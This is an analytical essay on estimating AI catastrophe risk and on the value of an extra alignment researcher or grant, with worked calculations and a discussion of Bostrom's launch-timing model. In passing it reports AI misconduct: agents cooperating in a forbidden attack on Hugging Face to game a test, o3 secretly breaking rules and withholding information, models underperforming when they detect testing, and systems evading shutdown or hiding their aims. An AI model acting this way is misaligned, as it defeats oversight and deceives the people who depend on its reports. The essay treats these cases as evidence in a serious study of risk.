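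The commenter also quoted Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer could do. A century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer. Chappell replied that Lovelace should have thought rapid progress unusually likely in her time, while being about 99 percent sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. This is a fair answer, because he needs only the remaining 1 percent. But another uneventful decade would then hardly count against him, and another commenter complained that such a claim is unfalsifiable.

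They also disagreed about how much weight to give AI companies' claims. The sceptic thought the companies would always say that superintelligence was close, since their funding depends on it. Another participant answered that investors risk their money on the companies' success, which is some evidence that the goal isn't absurd. The sceptic had met investors who didn't understand the technology. The sceptic's objections are a reason to discount what executives say, but independent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio are also worried.

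One reader gave a much lower estimate, guessing that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million and adding that no quantitative empirical model suggested otherwise. No such model supports that figure either. If superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving in that decade, the guess implies that its chance of killing everyone by the end of the decade, if it did arrive, is at most one in 100,000. Justifying that much confidence would require knowing a great deal about superintelligence.

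### What the incidents of 2026 add

Alignment and oversight both failed in the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that the safeguards in the Swiss cheese calculation can fail together more often than they would by chance. The attack also showed that hundreds of agents could cooperate on something their developer had forbidden.

But the agents were trying to find out how a test would score them, and there is no sign that they sought lasting power over anyone. Hugging Face could repair the damage. The incident is therefore evidence that AI systems will, like Thorstad's bank robber, pursue access and resources at other people's expense, but not that they would go so far as to disempower humanity.

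How far an AI incident should move someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on what they expected beforehand. Someone might think there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050, and that such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The incident should then double their odds from 2:98 to 4:98, which raises the probability to 3.9 percent. If they thought such incidents were about equally likely in both kinds of world, their estimate should hardly change.

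Developers also rate their own models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to make biological weapons. A high rating shows that a model could do serious harm if it escaped human control or someone misused it. It also makes it less likely that AI progress will stall before models become dangerous. But the probability of that harm also depends on the model's behaviour, its safeguards and who can use it. A low rating is reliable only if the tests are good, and a model may perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

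### What should change the estimate

The 2023 collaboration found that both sides would learn something if METR or a similar organisation concluded before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The estimated risk of catastrophe should rise further if a system did these things outside a test and for purposes nobody had given it. It should also rise if developers kept finding that fixes that worked on one generation of models failed on the next, or if they found systems hiding their aims from inspectors.

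If AI stopped improving for several years despite heavy spending, a technical plateau would be more likely and the estimate should fall. An international ban that inspectors could enforce should also lower it. SMARTmania reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development after the July attack and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, but their statements fall far short of such a ban.

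Researchers could get better evidence about alignment by inspecting a new model before release, predicting where it would cheat or deceive, and then testing those predictions in situations new to the model. If the predictions were right for one generation of models after another, including models more capable than the researchers at the tasks tested, there would be good reason to think that oversight could keep up as models improve. A year without a public incident would be much weaker evidence, since companies may have used their models more cautiously or failed to notice misbehaviour.

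## How much can one more researcher or grant change?

A doctor thinking of leaving medicine for alignment research needs to know both how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much one more researcher would lower the risk. If one more researcher would hardly lower it at all, critics say, she is like someone handing a wallet to Pascal's mugger.

In 2015 Robert Wiblin, a well-known figure in the effective altruism movement, asked critics to drop this comparison. Most people who worked on AI safety, he wrote, thought their chance of affecting the outcome was low but real. They saw it as similar to a voter's chance of changing an election result, or an extra scientist's chance of bringing forward a cure for malaria. He described what such a person might believe:

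1. There is a 10 percent chance that humanity will create a superintelligence within a hundred years.
2. There is a 30 percent chance that people can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
3. Five suitable people who start now and continue for their whole careers would add a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points, to the odds of solving it.

The team then has a 0.03 percent chance (0.1 × 0.003) of making the difference, and each member's share is 0.006 percent, or about one in 17,000. The calculation doesn't depend on an astronomically large payoff. Wiblin thought it quite reasonable to find these numbers far too optimistic, or to doubt that anyone can tell whether the work helps or harms, but he wanted critics to argue for those doubts.

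A commenter replied that the charge was still fair against Bostrom's style of argument, in which a tiny reduction in risk outweighs everything else. That seems right, because Wiblin's defence works for people who believe something like his three premises, but not for someone who would do the work even if its chance of helping were one in a quadrillion.

### A high risk is not enough

People often answer the charge by pointing out that an AI catastrophe is quite likely. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why this answer fails. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

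He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. You think there is one chance in a bajillion that the stranger can do it, but he reminds you that the fate of 10 bajillion people depends on the coin. When you object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he says it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50 percent.

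Nobody should find this argument persuasive. The baseline risk is enormous, but handing over your wallet would almost certainly not change it, and whether this is a Pascal's mugging depends on the difference your money would make.

Thornley nevertheless thinks that one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough. He argues that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is a weak reason, because most people are only a few introductions away from a president, and very few have ever changed a president's mind. He is surely right that the chance is not astronomically small, but it could still be far too small to justify a career.

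### People and governments

A commenter defended the answer Thornley had attacked. The commenter argued that people who say the risk is high are usually discussing what a government or a whole society should do, and assume that a large effort could greatly reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough for the United States government, but thought it far too doubtful to leave unstated when the question is what an individual should do.

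A government can choose the size of the whole effort. It can hire thousands of researchers, require tests before release and negotiate with other governments. The doctor can add only one contribution to what others are doing, so she has to ask whether she would be good at the work and who would do it if she didn't. Even when a country should clearly spend more on alignment research, it can be doubtful that she should change career.

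Another commenter thought that individuals could escape the charge too, because their contributions add up. Suppose the stranger approaches 10,000 people, and each wallet really raises the chance of heads by 0.005 percentage points. If they all pay, the chance rises from 50 to 100 percent. If they all follow a rule of ignoring such small chances, they keep their wallets but leave a 50 percent chance that everyone goes to hell, so the rule defeats their own purpose.

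This reply works only if the contributions add up. In Thornley's original story they don't, because if the stranger is lying, 10,000 wallets achieve no more than one. Some doubts about alignment research are similar, since if nobody can solve the problem in time, all the researchers fail together. But a shared doubt has to be extreme to make their total expected contribution negligible. Suppose there is only a 20 percent chance that the research can work at all, and that if it can, 10,000 researchers would lower the risk by five percentage points. Then they lower it by one point in expectation.

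### Precautions against one-in-a-million risks

Even one percentage point, divided among 10,000 people, gives each a chance of one in a million. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that people routinely act on such chances and nobody thinks them gullible. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and a failure leads to a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it in a briefing before each take-off. A pilot who skipped one briefing would probably still cope with a failure, so each precaution lowers the chance of a crash by much less than one in a million.

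Small risks also add up when repeated. Lewis roughly estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries an eight-in-a-million risk of serious injury. Someone who judged each crossing separately and ignored risks below one in 100,000 would never look. If they crossed once a day for seventy years, their chance of serious injury would be nearly one in five.

He argues only that we should compare a project that has a small chance of success with the alternatives instead of dismissing it. He doesn't claim that we should treat a chance of one in 10⁶⁰ in the same way, and he accepts that a project with a thousandth of the chance of success is, other things being equal, a thousand times less promising.

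The comparison with aviation is imperfect because airlines have records of millions of flights, while an alignment researcher's one in a million is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A commenter suggested that weak evidence makes a probability suspicious more than small size does. On this view, acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance of stopping an asteroid would be reasonable if good astronomical data supported that estimate. Lewis preferred to reduce a doubtful estimate, perhaps by several factors of ten, and then treat the lower number like any other. This is more useful to a donor because it leaves an estimate they can use to compare charities, although the size of the reduction is also a guess.

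### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 researchers together lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. Each accounts on average for

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives in expectation. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post that calls a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk a "microdoom", puts the cost of saving a life through the best global health charities at about $5,000. Saving 8,000 lives that way would cost $40 million.

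Suppose that a forty-year research career costs $8 million, including salary and computing power. The health charities could save 1,600 people with that money, so the average researcher does five times as much good. The result changes if the doctor would not be an average researcher, if others would have done her work, or if the work might do harm.

| Assumption changed | Reduction in risk from one more researcher | Lives saved in expectation |
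|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| She adds a tenth as much as the average researcher | 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| Other people would have done half of her work anyway | 1 in 2 million | 4,000 |
| There is a 30 percent chance that her work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it | 1 in 2.5 million | 3,200 |
| All three | 1 in 50 million | 160 |

The first change alone is enough to put her behind the health charities, and it is plausible. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* pointed out that the next researcher should expect to achieve less than the average one. The first 500 people probably provide much more than half of the protection that 1,000 would.

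One model in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* shows how large the gap can be. It assumes that 100,000 researchers would be ideal, that they would remove 20 percentage points of risk, and that the benefit grows with the logarithm of their number. With n researchers, the risk removed is then

20 × ln n ÷ ln 100,000 percentage points.

When there are 350 researchers, adding one more lowers the risk by about 49 in a million. When there are 10,000, adding one more lowers it by only 1.7 in a million, about a ninth of the average of 16 in a million per researcher.

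The post concludes that one more career removes at least one microdoom under every model it includes. But all the models assume that researchers can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk in total, so the conclusion is close to an assumption. The logarithmic model also implies that the first 350 people had already removed ten points, and there is no evidence of such a large effect.

Another of its models assumes that a tenth of the researchers do nine tenths of the good. In this model the average researcher removes 286 microdooms and the median researcher removes 31. The doctor can't know in advance which group she would join, but she can learn something by trying a short project before she resigns.

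Another researcher or grant could also realistically do harm. A commenter on Thornley's post said that most people in AI safety think some respected projects in the field make a catastrophe more likely, and disagree only about which ones. Thornley accepted that anyone entering the field should weigh the chance of causing a catastrophe against the chance of preventing one.

### How crowded the field has become

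When Wiblin wrote in 2015, adding five people to the 25 working on AI safety would have increased the effort by a fifth. According to a rough count of staff, the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety grew from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and the number working on policy and other non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. If the same percentage increase in effort still does as much good as Wiblin supposed, a newcomer's chance of making the difference has fallen from 60 in a million in 2015 to 2.5 in a million in a technical field of 600.

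These counts probably miss many people outside the specialist organisations. At three leading machine-learning conferences, the number of accepted papers on AI safety rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3 percent of all papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3 percent), before the last of that year's three conferences had taken place. Only about a sixth of the 2026 safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the line between safety papers and others is rough.

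The growth is uneven across topics. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 34 were about scheming and deception, and 9 were about control, which means keeping a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Researchers publish a lot of safety work as reports and blog posts rather than papers, so these topics are less neglected than they appear from paper counts alone. But the doctor would still be a larger addition to some topics than to others.

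Funding has grown even faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The figures for thirteen funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The totals include policy work but exclude AI companies' spending on their own research.

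This is many times the $100 million a year that Shulman and Thornley gave as an upper limit, but only about a twentieth of the $34 billion that Jones's simpler calculation supports after correction. The field can therefore be underfunded as a whole even though an extra dollar does less than it used to. On these figures, a dollar's share of the total in 2026 is less than a third of what it was in 2025.

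The field may now lack people who can use large sums well. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a search for founders of new safety organisations, with funding that Manifund lists as $200,000 to more than $200 million. A foundation that advertises for founders probably has more money than good organisations to give it to. But some small projects that reviewers endorse still go unfunded. In one $1 million funding round that closed in July, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 received money. A small donor who can recognise good projects may still make a difference there. Giving to an organisation that Coefficient would have funded anyway may mainly save Coefficient some money.

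Governments have also begun funding alignment research, on a smaller scale. The Alignment Project, a fund set up by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million, about £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. It has announced its first 60 grants.

### Whether the research works

More people and money help only if the research makes progress. Researchers have shown that some methods change how models behave. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained o3 to think through a set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which could explain part of the improvement. OpenAI's reduction after the Hugging Face attack was larger, at a hundredfold, but it applied to the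 test that had already gone wrong.

Results like these are good evidence that researchers can make today's systems safer, but they don't show how much a method will achieve on much more capable ones. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that nobody yet knows which approaches will prove most durable, and gives this as a reason to fund outside researchers whose ideas differ from the company's own. If five approaches each have a 10 percent chance of lasting and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If all five depend on the same assumption, that chance could be as low as 10 percent.

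A grant can also pay for skills that people need later. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped start, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack. The grants that built Redwood therefore helped the public learn what had happened. How much they helped depends on whom OpenAI would have brought in otherwise and what that group would have missed.

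AI systems may soon do much of the research, which would change the value of an extra person. Suppose that in three years they can do the work of 100,000 alignment researchers. An experiment that takes the doctor a year now might then take them an afternoon, so starting now would bring the result forward by only about two years. But if she found a way to make all that automated work 1 percent more useful, she would contribute as much as 1,000 researchers.

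The most valuable work might then be learning to tell when an AI's research is right. METR's investigators already had AI agents they considered unreliable do much of their reading on the Hugging Face attack. AI will probably help first with experiments that have a clear score, but a system can also score well by gaming the task without solving the problem. Misaligned automated researchers could produce results that make their successors look safer than they are. Automated researchers could also improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

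### When safety work raises the damage

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety: A climb to Armageddon?* that safety work could increase the eventual damage even if it succeeds for a while. They imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her climb. You would do better to refuse, because the chalk would take her higher without preventing the fall, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

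Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. A safety failure that directly kills at least 10,000 people is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work means that we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

On this argument, we shouldn't do safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a philosophical puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible, and they think it is hard to escape. Suppose that without safety research an AI would kill 10,000 people in 2030, and that with it nothing would go wrong until 2040, when a more powerful AI might kill 10 million. If we count only the first failure in each case, the research is worth doing only if it has more than a 99.9 percent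 chance of preventing the 2040 disaster.

They doubt that safety measures can become so reliable, because the measures depend on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, while a powerful system can do great damage without any. AI could help to protect people too, but even if its power to protect grew as fast as its power to harm, the harm would sometimes exceed the protection.

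However, an AI failure may not end AI development the way a fall ends a climb. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack and then resumed it. If companies also carried on after a disaster in 2030, they would still build more powerful AI by 2040, and it would be more dangerous without the safety research.

Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar reply. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should save it, even though the first place destroyed will then be a larger one. They accept this when the later attacks are certain to happen anyway. With AI, they say, a small disaster might lead people to prevent a large one, and systems that seem safe might attract money that brings the final disaster closer. Both effects are possible, but the case against safety work then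 depends on how companies and governments would react to a disaster, and the story of the climber gives no evidence about that.

Readers raised other objections in the comments on *AI safety*, a LessWrong post about the article. One remarked that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising alignment methods. If so, withholding alignment research won't slow them down. Another complained that the article overlooks the safety measure its opponents most want, a halt to development. Alignment research can help with this too, since tests that expose a dangerous system give governments a reason to stop development.

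The second premise is also doubtful, because the damage depends on what a failing system is trying to do as well as on how powerful it is. A well-aligned system that misunderstands an instruction may stop when somebody objects, but a hostile one won't. Cappelen and colleagues allow for this when they discuss handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber go higher but might still be worth having because she could grab them as she fell. Much alignment research aims to provide something like these handles.

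Other philosophers question how certain a disaster is. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) responds to the paper on AI survival stories that Cappelen and Hawthorne wrote with Simon Goldstein, arguing that they fail to show that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If a disaster is likely but not certain, safety work can prevent some disasters altogether, and its value depends on whether that benefit outweighs the greater damage when safety work fails.

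The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that if alignment makes it easier to get AI systems to do what people want, malicious people will find it easier to use them for harm. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, doubts that progress on alignment would do more harm than good overall. Much depends on whose wishes the system follows. A method that makes a model obey anyone who has a copy helps a terrorist as much as a doctor. If the method instead makes the model refuse to build weapons, and keeps users from removing the refusal, the doctor still benefits but the terrorist does not.

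Safety work can also speed up AI development by making AI easier to sell. Training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots more helpful and better at refusing dangerous requests, and helped create a mass market for them. One participant in an online debate about the field's strategy was confident in only two kinds of research, interpretability and the basic theory of how agents behave. He or she couldn't tell whether most of the rest was good, bad or neutral. A funder with similar doubts could favour projects that find faults over those that make a product ready for release. But some projects do both, since a company that learns about a fault may fix it and release the product sooner.

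## What changes when future people do not count

Alexander thought that someone who cares only about people now living would rarely act differently from a longtermist. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, took a similar view in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022; "EA" means effective altruism and "x-risk" means existential risk). He argued that a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI within our lifetimes is reason enough to work on the problem, so recruiters can leave out the philosophy about future generations.

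Eli Lifland, a forecaster, found this suspiciously convenient. In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), he doubted that people who disagree about whether future people count at all would still end up with the same priorities. Nanda's 1 percent is a baseline risk, and Nanda had not compared work to reduce it with other ways of helping people alive today.

### What else the money could buy

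Lifland's comparison uses the cost of saving one life:

cost per life = money spent ÷ (people who would die × share of the risk removed × risk).

For AI he borrowed an old estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would remove 1 percent of the risk. If the risk is 10 percent and the spending lasts thirty years, the cost is

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life.

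His other figures were as follows:

| Use of the money | Main assumption | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | Ten times as cost-effective as global health | $450 (for the equivalent of one human life) |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | About $2.5 billion removes 1% of a 3% risk | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk | $1,250 |
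| Global health | An estimate from GiveWell | $4,500 |

The inputs were so rough that Lifland treated all five as about equally good, and changing one input for nuclear risk is enough to reorder them. He said he assumed that nuclear risk is as easy to reduce as pandemic risk, but he made it ten times as expensive. With $2.5 billion for both, preventing nuclear war would cost $125 per life and come first. On the other hand, he assumed that any nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, which is the estimate for a full-scale one. A longtermist could still break the tie in favour of AI because humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war, but someone who counts only the living can't use that reason.

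These figures are four years old, and AI safety has far more money now. Several people who commented on Lifland's post expected diminishing returns, and some thought a logarithmic curve reasonable, under which each doubling of the budget removes the same share of the risk. Suppose the 80,000 Hours estimate was right for a field spending $100 million a year, so that a doubling removes 1 percent of the risk. The funders counted earlier plan to spend about $1.85 billion in 2026. Another $100 million a year would then be 0.076 of a doubling and would remove 0.076 percent of the risk.

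| Chance that AI kills everyone | Cost per life when the field spent $100 million a year | Cost per life at $1.85 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $375 | $4,900 |
| 5% | $750 | $9,900 |
| 1% | $3,750 | $49,000 |

On these assumptions, Nanda's 1 percent was just enough for AI safety to beat global health in 2022, but it no longer is. At 10 percent, AI safety is roughly level with the best health charities. Animal welfare would still be ten times better than either if Lifland's rough figure holds, but that depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's. 80,000 Hours' estimate could also be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and a donor who can pick unusually good projects will do better than average.

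Another commenter noticed that counting lives instead of years of life favours AI safety. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Over the next twenty years some will die of other causes and the rest will grow older, so a catastrophe at the end of that time would take only about half as many years from them as one tomorrow. A malaria net may give a small child another sixty years. Counting years of life makes AI safety look nearly three times worse than in the table.

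None of this refutes Shulman and Thornley, because they set a much easier test. At a 1 percent risk, saving a life costs $49,000, or about $1.2 million if only American lives count. A government that values each American life at $10 million should pay that. But Lifland was advising people who want to do the most good anywhere in the world, and a project that passes the government's test can still be a poor choice for them.

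A donor can reverse the ranking without counting trillions of future people. In the 1 percent row, AI safety costs about ten times as much per life as global health. The two are equally cost-effective for someone who thinks losing all later generations would be nine times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Many people who have never heard of longtermism probably think extinction is at least that bad. One of the writers Lifland had criticised similarly replied that his own view rested on a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad". Lifland answered that recruiters should then say so. That seems fair, since a recruit who joined only to protect living people might have done better elsewhere by their own standards.

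People can also reject this kind of arithmetic and still put poor people first. Contractualism is the moral theory that we should be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues that this theory generally favours helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has the higher expected value. It may also favour helping very poor people over protecting living people from AI. A child who will probably catch malaria seems to have a stronger claim to a donor's help than someone whose risk of death the same money would lower by one in a billion.

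### Surgery or Russian roulette

The calculations above assume that a person saved from an AI catastrophe lives only as long as they would have anyway. If superintelligence could cure ageing, a safe transition would be worth far more to them, but they would also have a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long people alive today should be willing to wait for it. He leaves out future generations, although his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* did much to make them central to the subject.

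Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people die every day as things are. His first calculation has three steps:

1. The average person has about 40 years left.
2. If superintelligence goes well, medicine might lower everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.
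3. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises expected lifespan whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

The condition holds if x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would drop to 33 percent.

That compares launching now with never launching. Waiting may be better than either if researchers can use the time to make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying in each year of waiting, and research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5 percent chance of dying first, but each later year removes less. The best time to launch in this model is after 9.4 years, when the chance of AI killing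 everyone is still about 19 percent. Waiting one more year would raise the chance of survival only from 81 to 83 percent, which doesn't make up for the people who would die in the meantime.

Discounting makes people more patient. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years today, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33, because most of those years are so far away. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching is then

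1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6 ≈ 44 percent,

instead of 97.

Counting future generations changes the answer much more. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of deploying superintelligence against the protection it could give from other existential threats, such as bioweapons. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do whatever people can. On this approach, the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. By Ord's estimates, the existential risk from everything except AI is about 7 percent a century, or 0.07 percent a year. That is about 35 times lower than the average person's annual risk of dying in Bostrom's model.

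The first two columns of delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column comes from applying Binder's principle to Ord's figure, on the assumption that a successful launch would end the other existential risks.

| AI risk at the start, and how fast it falls | Best delay for living people | With a 3% discount rate | Best delay if all future generations count |
|---|---|---|---|
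| 5%, falling by 10% a year | None | None | 19 years |
| 20%, falling by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | 32 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% a year | None | 29 years | About 200 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 41 years |
| 50%, falling by 50% a year | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 9 years |

So people who agree about the risk and how fast research reduces it can still disagree by decades about when to launch. In the first row, the risk is 5 percent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Someone who counts only living people would launch immediately, while a longtermist would wait until the risk was below 1 percent.

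The last two rows also show why both of them should want faster alignment research. If researchers could remove half of the remaining risk each year instead of a tenth, living people would wait less than half as long and face a 3 percent risk at launch instead of 19 percent. Their expected remaining lifespan would rise from about 910 years to about 1,230. So the hope of a longer life needn't drive people out of the field, as MacAskill feared it would, though anyone who joined for that reason would be a poor ally in a campaign for a long pause.

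But research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it in their work. He expects it to slow down again after they have solved the easier problems. In most of his later models, the best plan is to reach that system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers also have tests that dangerous systems tend to fail, they should let the results determine the length of the pause, launching early if the system keeps passing and continuing to work on it if it doesn't.

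Bostrom insists that the analysis is partial and doesn't by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations, digital minds and much else, and it assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. A real pause might come too early, leaving people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It might also push the work into secret military programmes, or last so long that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He is least worried about a leading company using up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are now only months apart.

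### Who agreed to the operation?

Most objections concern what the surgery comparison leaves out. One is that the gain may be smaller than Bostrom assumes. When he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, several readers asked where the 1,400 years came from. He agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary. He had chosen it to show that launching could raise life expectancy even at a high risk.

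The more damaging version of this objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research raised life expectancy to 200 years, the limit on acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 86 percent with no discounting, but from 44 to 12 percent with a 3 percent discount rate. Bostrom says that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer wait, and he models its effects, but he never estimates how likely it is. Some readers thought this omission strange because the paper is about saving people from old age.

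The treatment may not reach everyone either. If it reached only a tenth of humanity, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk for the average person would still be 77 percent. But the other nine tenths would be risking their lives so that others could live longer.

Failure could also be worse than death. A reader pointed out that if AI obeyed a few powerful people, they could hold everyone else in servitude for as long as they liked. If we count 1,400 years of that as being as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the launch is worthwhile only when

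(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40,

which puts the limit at 49 percent even without discounting.

The choice of launch date also raises a question of fairness, because an 80-year-old has less reason to wait than a child. With a 3 percent discount rate and Bostrom's other assumptions, someone with eight years left gains from an immediate launch if the risk is below about 80 percent, while for a child with seventy years left the limit is about 31 percent. Bostrom observes that giving extra weight to people who are badly off moves the best date earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

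Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in the model could also stand for the share of humanity that dies. A reader replied that the first calculation would then justify killing 97 percent of people for certain if the rest lived slightly more than 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the calculation was only about life expectancy and was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even when the numbers match. Both points are reasonable, but the second also counts against him. If it matters how people come to die as well as how many do, a gain in average lifespan isn't enough to decide whether to launch.

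In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, raises the question of consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for 8 billion people, many of whom would refuse. Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population rather than everyone, because requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He calls it shockingly elitist that the paper he criticises never mentions consent.

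He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He suggests that ordinary people, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, won't say 95 percent or even 1 percent, but will find the question absurd. They may have other hopes, such as seeing their grandchildren grow up in a world they recognise. Bostrom anticipates part of this objection. Old people who would gain from an early launch may prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This reply doesn't cover people who, like Häggström, simply want humanity to continue.

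Even a weak wish to help future generations makes a large difference to how long people would wait before launch. One reader changed the model to assume that people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of all future generations. In the example where a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19 percent.

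Defenders of the paper answered that people show little sign of caring about the distant future. They have fewer children than they used to, and their governments run up debts and do little about climate change. This is good evidence that most people care much less about future generations than about themselves. It doesn't show that they care less than a tenth as much, or that they would be indifferent to extinction.

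Bostrom told his critics that he doesn't hold the purely person-affecting view. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views, so someone should work out what it implies. Häggström fears that executives will still read the paper as permission to race. The calculations show that a person who counts only the living can reasonably want superintelligence despite a serious risk, but not that anyone may impose that risk on people who have refused it.

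### If AI took our place

Counting future generations usually strengthens the case for preventing extinction, but with AI it can also weaken it. If an asteroid kills everyone, Earth may never again have a civilisation, whereas AI systems that kill everyone will still exist and might spread through the galaxy in our place. If those systems have experiences and their lives go well, much of the future's value would survive on an impersonal view, which holds that it doesn't matter whether the beings who enjoy the future are human.

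A few people, sometimes called successionists, would welcome such heirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec called his 1988 book about intelligent machines *Mind Children*. But the argument matters even to people who find the prospect horrible, because it affects how longtermists should rank the dangers. Take Ord's 10 percent for AI and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. If every AI catastrophe led to a future that was, on average, 70 percent as good as ours would have been, the expected loss from AI would be

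10% × 0.3 = 3%

of the future's value, the same as from pandemics. With better successors, pandemics would be the larger problem. For people who count only the living, nothing changes, because 8 billion people die in either case.

One reply is that the successors might feel nothing, which would leave the galaxy like Bostrom's Disneyland without children. Another is that even if they did have experiences, there is little reason to expect their lives to go well. An AI that killed everyone to get what it wanted would have shown no concern for other beings, and it might treat the AIs it built just as badly. If billions of them suffered, that future would be worse than an empty one.

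Defenders of the argument can answer that today's AI systems learn from human writing and might keep some human values. People might also treat digital minds badly, as in the example of the digital workers who counted for nothing, so a future under human control wouldn't automatically be better. But people who survive can still change how they treat digital minds, and they could create happy ones without humanity dying out.

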